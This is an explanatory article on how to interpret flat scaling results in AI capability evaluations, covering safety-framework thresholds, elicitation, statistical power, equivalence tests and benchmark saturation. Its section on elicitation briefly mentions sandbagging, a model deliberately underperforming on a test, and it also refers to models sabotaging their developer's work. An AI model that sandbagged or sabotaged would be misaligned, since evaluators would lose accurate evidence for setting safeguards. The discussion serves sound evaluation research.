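# Flat scaling in AI capability evaluations: what it shows and what it can justify

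## What a flat scaling result is

A flat scaling result is a finding that larger or newer AI models score no better on a test than smaller or older ones. This is surprising because scores on many standard tests have risen steadily as developers have used more computation in training. Researchers have reported flat or nearly flat results for persuasion, deception and certain kinds of reasoning. Developers' safety policies tie safeguards to what a model can do, so a flat result for a dangerous skill can serve as a reason to leave safeguards as they are. Whether it is a good reason depends on why the scores are flat and how high they already are.

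### Evaluations and scaling curves

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by the share the model gets right. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one for hacking, with 12 hard challenges in which the model must break into a practice system. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, and the earlier Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. In a test of persuasion, human participants state an opinion before and after talking with the model, and the score is the average change.

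To draw a scaling curve, a researcher gives several models the same test and plots each model as a point, with its scale along the bottom and its score up the side. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it more often means training compute, the amount of arithmetic done in the training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some researchers prefer effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency produces a ninefold "effective scaleup". The bottom axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten.

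*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) drew such curves from about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks. Each curve marks the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, that score was 0.83 on an instruction-following test and 0.54 on a set of hard mathematics problems. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute described the curves about as well as a more flexible formula and predicted later models slightly better.

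The logarithm comes from the way training works. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls roughly as a power of compute, $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same proportion. If a task requires the model to get $T$ pieces of text right in a row, its chance of success is about $e^{-LT}$, or $e^{-ATC^{-\alpha}}$. Plotted against $\log C$, this is an S-curve known as the Gompertz function, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses it to explain why benchmark scores look S-shaped. The underlying ability, measured as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ where $\epsilon$ is the error rate, instead rises by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, at least while errors are rare.

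*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a similar shape by modelling the score as a function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 100% on a benchmark that is far too easy, 0% on one that is far too hard, and rises roughly linearly with capability in between. This treats capability as a single number, which the paper notes is a simplification. On the standard S-curve, the slope at a score $s$ is proportional to $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. A capability gain that adds 13 points near the middle of the range therefore adds only about one point near 98%.

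Scores do not always rise with scale. Zhang and colleagues often found a larger base model, meaning one that has had only its main training run, scoring below a smaller one. The best scores at each scale rose much more consistently among models that had also gone through post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds. Post-training has itself become a second kind of scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied training that rewards successful answers and fitted the results with an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute, and both fitted the measured range well, so a steady rise over a measured range does not show whether the curve will later level off.

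### Elicitation and propensity

The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, compute and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In the hacking test above, Google let the model run commands, write programs and search the web. It gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 18% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and a 98% chance within 200. The difference comes entirely from inference compute, the computation the model uses while answering.

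*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of improvement after training. It concedes that there is no clear stopping point, because there is always another way to raise the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than changing the model version. A model may also score below its ability on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

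Capability is what a model can do when a task calls for it, and propensity is how often it does it unprompted. A flat curve for one is not evidence of a flat curve for the other. Google tests the two separately for manipulation. One test counts how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and another measures whether people change their beliefs or behavior after talking with it. Anthropic likewise lists them as different kinds of evidence that a model will not sabotage its developer's work, since a model may be unable to do so unnoticed or may not be inclined to.

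### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It derives each one from a path to severe harm and sets it at the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm. Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level and assesses a model more closely if it crosses one. If the assessment shows that the model has reached none of the framework's levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities that the harm requires. This is called an inability argument, and it is where people are most tempted to use a flat result.

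OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

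Developers sometimes act before they have proof that a model has reached a critical capability level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Google has a similar rule. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

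Such policies vary in how binding they are. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research center on AI governance. The current version keeps the thresholds but separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI also notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

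### Five readings of a flat curve

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half could no longer reliably distinguish between the leading models. It calls a benchmark saturated only when the leading scores are also close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. It uses "stagnation" for scores that cluster at a lower level, and lists several possible causes, including noise, an insensitive test and real limits of the models. Much the same causes can flatten a whole scaling curve, and with one addition they give five readings of a flat result.

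The data may be too noisy to show a rise. A model that gets half of 100 questions right has a standard error of 5 percentage points on its score, so a real improvement of 5 points from one model to the next will usually go unnoticed.

Or scores may be at the test's ceiling or floor, so close to the maximum or minimum that real differences between models barely affect them. Gemini 3 Pro's results on Google's hacking tests are an example of both. It solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, so later models could solve only one more. Google reported that it solved none of the 13 newer challenges, which simulate whole attacks from start to finish, and a much weaker model would presumably have scored zero too.

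Under-elicitation flattens a curve when the testers' methods hold back larger models more than smaller ones, so the larger models' extra ability doesn't show up in their scores. For example, a tight limit on answer length would lower scores most for models that can make good use of long reasoning.

A flat result may also mean that scale is the wrong axis because something else drives the skill. Post-training is the obvious candidate. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the mathematics scores attainable with a fixed amount of pre-training compute kept improving from one period to the next, so something other than that compute was raising them. If a skill depended on post-training alone, a plot of it against model size would be flat even while the skill was improving quickly.

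Finally, ability may have reached a plateau. People tend to consider this explanation first, but it is the hardest to establish because the evidence for it is mostly failed attempts to make the curve rise by other means.

The readings differ in what they predict if somebody changes the study:

| Reading | More participants or questions | Harder items | Better elicitation | Different post-training |
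|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | Error shrinks and a rise appears | Any rise stays hidden in the noise | Scores may go up, but the slope stays unclear | Scores may go up, but the slope stays unclear |
| Ceiling or floor | Still flat, with less error | At a ceiling, larger models pull ahead; at a floor, nothing changes and the test needs easier items | Little room to gain at a ceiling; at a floor, the strongest models may get off zero | As with better elicitation |
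| Under-elicited models | Still flat, with less error | Still flat, at a lower score | Larger models gain more and a rise appears | A rise may appear, if the training brings out ability the models already had |
| Wrong axis | Still flat, with less error | Still flat, at a lower score | Similar gains at every size, if any | Scores shift at every size, and the curve against scale stays flat |
| Plateau | Still flat, with less error | Still flat, at a lower score | Little or no gain at any size | Little or no gain at any size |

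These predictions assume that a study has only one of the problems, but real studies can have two or three at once. More participants help only with noise. A study of ten thousand people talking to badly prompted models would precisely estimate the wrong quantity. The last two columns overlap because testers sometimes use extra training as a form of elicitation. Comparing how much each model gains helps distinguish under-elicitation from a wrong axis. If the large models gain most, they had ability that the original test didn't elicit. If a small model gains as much as a large one, size was probably not what mattered.

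### Slope and level

Flatness concerns the slope of a curve, and a threshold concerns its level. Take two invented skills, each scored from 0 to 100, with a capability threshold at 60 for both:

| Training compute (FLOP) | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 31 | 29 | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| Skill B | 74 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 75 |

A straight line fitted to the scores for skill A rises by 0.1 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the line for skill B falls by 0.1, so both are flat by any ordinary standard. But every model is far below the threshold on A and well above it on B. The flat result on B is not reassuring, because even the smallest model is above the threshold. That model used one ten-thousandth of the largest one's training compute, so far more people could afford to train it. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was not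 significantly better at manipulating people than its predecessor, and that its results did not come near the alert threshold. Either claim could have been true without the other.

The causes of a flat result also affect slope and level differently. Suppose each score in the table has a standard error of 5 points. The standard error is then about 2 points for skill A's average and about 6 points for the fitted rise from the smallest model to the largest. Noise of that size could easily hide a rise of 10 points, but it could not account for the 29-point gap between skill A and its threshold. Under-elicitation could account for that gap, because if better prompts and tools added 35 points to every model's score, skill A would cross the threshold with its curve as flat as before.

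## Establishing that the scores are flat

A study that finds no statistically significant rise in score with scale has not shown that there is no rise. A significance test assumes that the true effect is zero and measures how surprising the data would then be. In a small study, the same data may be no more surprising if the true effect is fairly large. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. It enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800, so it had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up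 to 20 percentage points.

This mistake is very common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76–85% of psychology articles discussing a nonsignificant result treated it as showing no effect. Only 4–8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Several flat results in a row don't prove there is no effect either. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which 19 found no significant benefit. Taken together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

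### The slope and its standard error

The simplest summary of a scaling curve is a straight line:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

Here $a$ sets the height of the line, and $b$ is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in compute. The standard error of $b$ measures how far the estimated slope would typically fall from the true one if researchers repeated the study:

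$$SE(b) = \frac{s}{d\sqrt{m}}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of models, $d$ is the standard deviation of their $\log_{10}(\text{compute})$, and $s$ is the typical distance of a model's score from the line.

With five models spaced a factor of ten apart, from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, and noise of 5 points in each score, the standard error of the slope is about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. Either quadrupling the number of models or doubling their spread on the logarithmic axis would halve it. A sixth model at $10^{24}$ FLOP, in the middle of the range, would not reduce it, while a second model at $10^{26}$ would cut it by about 13%. Zhang and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose which models to test. They started with models at the extremes of the compute range and near the steepest part of the curve, then added those that reduced the curve's uncertainty most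 for their cost. For about 20% of the cost of testing every model, this gave nearly the same curves, and on two benchmarks 5% was enough.

The noise in each score comes from two places:

$$s^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is real variation between models of the same scale, for example because their developers post-trained them differently. The second is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of participants or questions $n$ grows ($\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores). Adding participants doesn't reduce the first term. A persuasion study with five models and 100,000 participants still has only five data points on the effect of compute, and treating every participant as an independent observation of that effect makes the standard error far too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a similar problem with benchmarks that ask several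 questions about the same passage. On one reading test, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

The analyst also has to estimate the scatter around the line from the same few models. With five models, this widens the 95% confidence interval from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 3.18.

### How large a rise a study can miss

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually detect. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time (the study's statistical power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Under this convention, the minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

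Suppose a persuasion study measures attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and 200 people talk to each model. The standard error of each model's average is $20/\sqrt{200}$, or 1.4 points, and that of the gap between two models is 2.0 points. The minimum detectable difference is therefore about 5.6 points. But the persuasion gain that researchers have measured for a tenfold increase in compute is only about 1.6 points. The number of people per model needed to detect a gap that small is

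$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 20}{1.6}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}500$$

With 200 people per model, the study would have about one chance in eight of finding it.

Fitting a line to several models is more efficient than comparing two. A study of five models spread over a 10,000-fold range of compute, with 200 people per model, could detect a slope as small as about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in compute if sampling error were the only noise. If the models also scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest detectable slope would rise to about 2.9 points, and it would still be 2.7 with an unlimited number of participants. These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst already knows the size of the scatter.

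Benchmarks vary widely in how small a difference they can detect. *MedHELM* (2025) reports minimum detectable differences between pairs of models ranging from 0.8 to 8.7 points on a collection of medical tests. A 5-point gain from scale would be easy to detect where the minimum is 0.8 points and would usually be missed where it is 8.7. Miller estimates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models that answer the same questions. Using the same questions lets the analyst compare the models question by question, which removes much of the variation due to question difficulty. Collecting several answers to each question also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

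Researchers can do these power calculations before they collect data. In an *Ecology* note on detecting trends, Gerrodette wrote that even "quick and dirty" estimates would show that many proposed designs have unacceptably low power.

### Testing for flatness

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the curve is flat. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest rise that would not matter. The curve counts as flat only if the whole confidence interval for the slope lies inside that margin. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a test at the 5% level should use a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin.

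Ecologists have used equivalence testing to study whether animal populations are stable. In *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, Dixon and Pechmann (2005) proposed treating a trend as negligible if the population would take more than 20 years to double or halve. They tested four amphibian populations and found significant evidence of a negligible trend in only one. In *Determining Negligible Associations in Regression*, Alter and Counsell (2023) applied equivalence testing to regressions with several predictors, so an analyst could adjust for differences in post-training while testing whether the effect of compute is negligible.

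Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives five possible outcomes, as the textbook chapter *4.3 Equivalence tests* points out. The table shows them for invented slopes and a margin of 2 points in either direction, using the same interval for both tests to keep things simple:

| Interval for the rise per tenfold compute | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.8 to 1.1 | Flat, within the margin |
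| 0.3 to 1.5 | Rising, but too slowly to matter |
| −1.0 to 4.2 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 4.9 | Rising, possibly fast enough to matter |
| 2.4 to 5.0 | Rising fast enough to matter |

A report of "no significant rise" could describe either the first row or the third. Even in the first row, the result applies only to the average score, which can hide opposite trends on different tasks.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared 12 models' scores in the two languages with a margin of 10 points, and all 12 passed. Four of them had detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points, so a margin of 3 points could have led to a different conclusion. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models from the same tier, because the gap between that tier and another was 30 to 48 points.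 For a safety threshold, the distance left to the threshold is a natural starting point for choosing the margin. If the best model is 12 points below the threshold and the developer expects its next model to use 100 times as much compute, a slope of 6 points per tenfold increase in compute would reach it. The margin should then be well below 6, and only the upper end of the interval matters.

Narrow margins take a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to run more cheaply, performs about as well as the original. None of them had set a numerical margin in advance. Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

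$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{p}}{M}\right)^2$$

where $M$ is the margin and $p$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. With the median value of $p$ in Singh's data, 12%, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions, and halving the margin quadruples the number. Models of different sizes probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. If they disagreed on 30% of questions, the requirement would be about 4,600. The formula also assumes that the true difference is exactly zero, and any real difference raises the number further.

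*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models taking the US law school admission test, ran equivalence tests with a 2-point margin on 1,037 practice questions. It did not run them on the official 77-question exam, where each question is worth 1.3 points.

### A formal definition of a plateau

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, offer a formal definition of a "scaling plateau". They studied inference compute, so their curves show what happens when the same model works on a task for longer. The horizontal axis is the context budget, the amount of text that may build up during the task, including the model's own output and the results from its tools. For each step from one budget to the next, they calculate the average change in score across tasks, $\bar d_k$, and a lower confidence bound on it:

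$$C_k = \bar d_k - z\,SE_k$$

Here $SE_k$ is the standard error of the change and $z$ sets the confidence level. The position of the plateau in the list of budgets is then

$$k^* = \max\{k : C_k > 0\} + 1$$

The plateau begins at the last budget whose score is significantly higher than the score at the previous budget. If there is no such budget, the plateau begins at the smallest budget tested.

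In their worked example, Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted 189 web-search tasks drawn from a pool of 1,909. It attempted each task once at each of five budgets, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The first three steps brought significant gains. For the last step, from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, the lower bound was −4.5 percentage points, which put the plateau at 112,000.

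This definition has no margin, so it treats "no significant gain" as a plateau. A lower bound of −4.5 points doesn't rule out a gain, and the definition never uses the upper bound. If the model's result changed on a fifth of the 189 tasks between two budgets, the average gain would have to exceed about 5 points to count as significant, and the test would miss a true gain of that size half the time. A smaller sample makes an early plateau more likely, and with a small enough sample almost every curve would have one from the start. Li and colleagues also describe a correction for testing several steps at once. The correction sets a stricter standard for significance, which is sensible when searching for gains but here makes it easier to declare a plateau.

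Li and colleagues write that spacing the budgets more finely locates the plateau more precisely, but it also makes the gain at each step smaller and harder to detect. Ten gains of 1 point could all be nonsignificant even though the score had risen by 10 points. An equivalence test on the total rise beyond the proposed plateau would avoid most of these problems. Because each curve follows one model, a plateau does not show whether a larger model would do better.

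### Choosing the horizontal axis

A score can be flat against one measure of scale and rise steeply against another. The number of parameters is easy to look up for models that anyone can download, but it doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took about as much compute to train as one with 60 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Some models also use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion.

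Compute avoids these problems but leaves out improvements in method. Effective compute includes them, but it requires estimating how much each improvement was worth, usually from how much compute an older method would have needed to perform equally well. If the measure of performance includes the skill under study, effective compute depends partly on the scores being plotted against it.

Release dates are nearly always known, but plotting scores against them combines the effects of compute, data, algorithms and post-training. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of size from that of time by estimating a score near the top of the range for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge. Scores plotted against release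 date would therefore have risen steeply even if nobody had built a larger model.

A general capability score, estimated from many benchmarks, can be used in place of compute when a developer hasn't disclosed it. A flat curve against this score means that the skill doesn't improve as models get better overall. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some skills could behave this way. They used principal component analysis, which combines scores into uncorrelated components, ordered by how much of the variation between models each explains. Three components explained about 95% of the variation across their six benchmarks, but only the first clearly rose with compute, while the other two were almost flat.

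If compute drives most of the variation, the first combination will absorb most of the upward trend, and the others have to be uncorrelated with the first, so their flatness is partly a product of the method. That flatness doesn't show that two thirds of what models can do has stopped improving. A benchmark score that includes a large share of the first combination will still rise, but a test that mostly measured one of the others could stay flat while models improved in general.

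### Undisclosed sizes and differing post-training

Many developers don't publish the size or training compute of their leading models. An analyst who leaves those models out loses the upper end of the range, which makes the slope less certain. Guessing their compute has a different effect. Random errors in the guesses shrink the estimated slope by a factor of

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+u^2}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $d$ is again the spread of the models' true scale. With a spread of one factor of ten and typical errors of half that on the logarithmic axis, the slope comes out at 80% of its true value. If the spread is only as large as the errors, it comes out at half. The confidence interval gives no warning of this, so a curve can pass an equivalence test because the guesses were poor. Errors can also create a rise. If analysts guess a model's size partly from how well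 it performs, the models with the highest scores will tend to get the largest estimates.

Post-training can raise or lower the fitted slope. Suppose the true slope is 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a developer has five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last. If the two smallest get extra post-training that adds 8 points to each of their scores, the fitted slope falls to 0.6, which most studies would report as flat. If the two largest get it instead, the fitted slope rises to 5.4. In that second case, the fitted slope would be 2.4 even if compute had no effect.

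Differences of this size do occur. On Zhang and colleagues' hard mathematics test, one model built on a base model with a billion parameters scored 48%, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. They did not establish the cause but note that such isolated jumps can come from training too closely on a particular benchmark or from test questions leaking into the training data. Both models have the same position on the horizontal axis, so including the first one could change a study's slope considerably.

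### Model families and leaderboards

The cleanest evidence comes from a controlled family, a set of models that one developer trains at several sizes on similar data and with the same methods. Differences between these models are much more likely to come from scale. But a family usually has only a few models, often over a narrow range of sizes, and its slope may be specific to that developer's methods. Leaderboards, which rank models from many developers, include thousands of models over a much wider range. Zhang and colleagues caution that their leaderboard plots are not a controlled scaling law, because the plots also reflect which models people submitted, how they trained them and which benchmarks they targeted.

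The choice of models can reverse a finding of flat scores. In a dataset that included many closed models from leading companies, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that scores on two mathematics tests rose with compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, clearly did rise. Among the open models, the estimated effect of size on one of the mathematics tests was positive. On an older leaderboard, extra compute brought little or no gain on five of six tests by the third of four periods. Zhang and colleagues suspect those tests were too old or their questions had leaked into training data.

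Even a well-controlled model family can give a misleading flat result if it contains only base models. In Zhang and colleagues' data, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but scores rose much more clearly with size after post-training.

An analyst can combine some of the strengths of both kinds of data by fitting a separate starting level for each family and a common slope:

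$$\text{score} = a_{\text{family}} + b\,\log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

The slope then depends only on comparisons within families, so it no longer changes if one developer's models all score 10 points higher because of better post-training. This doesn't help if developers post-train larger models more heavily than smaller ones. Families with only one model contribute nothing to the estimate.

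## Checking whether the test can still register a difference

Even a precisely measured slope of zero is weak evidence about ability if the test had no room to register a rise. Exam designers have a standard way to work out how much room a test has. In their simplest model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

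$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The unit of this gap is the logit. A gain of one logit always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, but its effect on the score depends heavily on the starting point:

| Score before | Score after a gain of one logit | Questions needed to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | 73% | about 70 |
| 98% | 99.3% | about 1,300 |

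The last column assumes equally hard questions and the usual 80% chance of detection. A 200-question test would easily detect the gain in the middle of the range but usually miss it at either end.

Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, and differences near it are harder to detect. With four options, a model that knows 1% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 25.8%. If the share it knows rises by one logit, it scores 27.0%. Guessing adds so much noise that detecting this difference takes about 19,000 questions.

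A test with questions of mixed difficulty can register differences across a wider range of ability. Suppose a test has five equal groups of questions, each two logits harder than the last. A model whose ability matches the hardest group scores 87%, and a gain of one logit takes it to 94%. If all the questions were of middle difficulty, the same gain would take it from 98.2% to 99.3%. However, the mixed test is less sensitive in the middle of the range, where a one-logit gain adds 10 points instead of 23. A ceiling can also affect just one part of a skill, such as task completion in persuasive writing, where leading models already produce coherent, on-topic messages almost every time.

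### Faulty answers and small test sets

A test's real ceiling is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a model that always answers correctly will score about 94%. An analyst who sees a model at 93% may think it has 7 points left to gain when it has only about one. A score well above the real ceiling is suspicious, because a model can match the key's wrong answers only by making the same mistakes, by luck or by having seen the key.

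Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaks into training data. They also cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix problems in real software and automated tests check the results. On many of the tasks that models often failed, those tests rejected working solutions.

Small test sets lower the usable ceiling further. Suppose a model's true score is $s$ and its successor is perfect. With $n$ questions, a comparison will usually detect the improvement only if

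$$s \le \frac{n}{n+7.8}$$

This limit comes from requiring the gap to a perfect score, $1-s$, to be at least 2.8 standard errors. It is about 99% for 1,000 questions, 93% for 100 and very roughly 60% for 12. If a model scores above the limit, even a successor that answers every question correctly will often not show a statistically significant gain.

### How common saturation is

To measure how often leading scores bunch together, Akhtar and colleagues started with 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, its size and whether its test questions were public. The study's saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$,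 with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $SE$ is the estimated standard error of the gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with $SE$ and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counted as high saturation.

That count depends on an unusual choice. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the index treats a test with $n$ questions as though it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation even though the 2-point gap is more than four times its ordinary standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks' ranking changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five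 saturation categories. Using the full number can only lower the index, so it cannot increase the count of saturated benchmarks.

The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models clustered at 40% can look as saturated as five clustered at 98%, even though the first case is stagnation by the study's own definition. The figure of 29 is best read as a count of benchmarks on which the leading models are hard to tell apart, whether or not their scores are near the true ceiling.

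Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. Developers have had longer to train toward older benchmarks, and the questions have had longer to leak, though the study does not establish which of these matters. The raw trend with age was modest and not statistically significant, with high saturation in 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years and 55% of those more than five years old. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect if they separate models better. But this relationship comes partly from the index formula, which includes the number of questions and gives a larger test a lower index even if the gap between models stays the same.

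Benchmarks with private test sets were not detectably less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers can optimize for a familiar kind of question without seeing the actual questions. That is plausible, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much about whether secrecy helps. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

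### Comparing the same models on another test

A cluster of scores is easier to interpret alongside the same models' results on other tests. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared published scores for 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. As of March 2026, the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is too large for the benchmark to rank the five reliably. Some of the contrast arises because Amin chose the five for their high coding scores, which tends to make those scores similar.

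This objection applies less to the score table in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). On the telecom part of τ2-bench, which tests how well models use tools to complete tasks, five leading models scored between 97.9% and 99.3%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the same five ranged from 31.1% to 77.1%. The spread on the puzzles is 33 times as large in percentage points but less than twice as large in logits (2.0 against 1.1). The telecom figure in logits is very uncertain, because near 100% a tiny error in the score becomes a large error in logits. Still, the comparison shows that much of the apparent difference between a flat curve and a steep one can come from where the scores fall on the scale.

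Benchmark ceilings have also misled people about dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines why Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had looked similar at hacking. Many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to saturated, and newer ones that were further from saturation showed a large gap. The models also looked similar because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that really was about as good as GPT-5.5.

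### All-or-nothing scoring

Long tasks can have a floor that comes from the scoring rule. If a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right, its chance of success is $p^{10}$, where $p$ is the chance of success at each step:

| Success per step | Whole task completed | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.3 |
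| 0.8 | 10.7% | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 5.9 |

The first three rows would look nearly flat on a chart of completed tasks, although the model improves as fast there as in the later rows. Telling a model at 0.5 from one at 0.6 would take about 2,100 runs of each if the evaluator counted only completed tasks. Counting the steps completed would cut that to about 180.

Partial credit can mislead because the steps may not be equally important. A model might get better at the easy opening steps but make no progress on the one that stops it from finishing, so the curve would rise even though the model was no closer to completing the task. Partial credit is therefore more useful for detecting changes in performance than for judging whether a model has reached a threshold. However, if the threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help, a half-finished attack may matter a good deal.

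The same arithmetic figured in a dispute about whether large models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which models scored near chance over a wide range of scale and then improved sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rules could produce this pattern. An answer to a multiplication problem usually counts only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a long flat stretch followed by a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for nearly correct answers, the curves rose gradually. With more test questions, they also detected some ability in the smaller models under the original rule. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden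 abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

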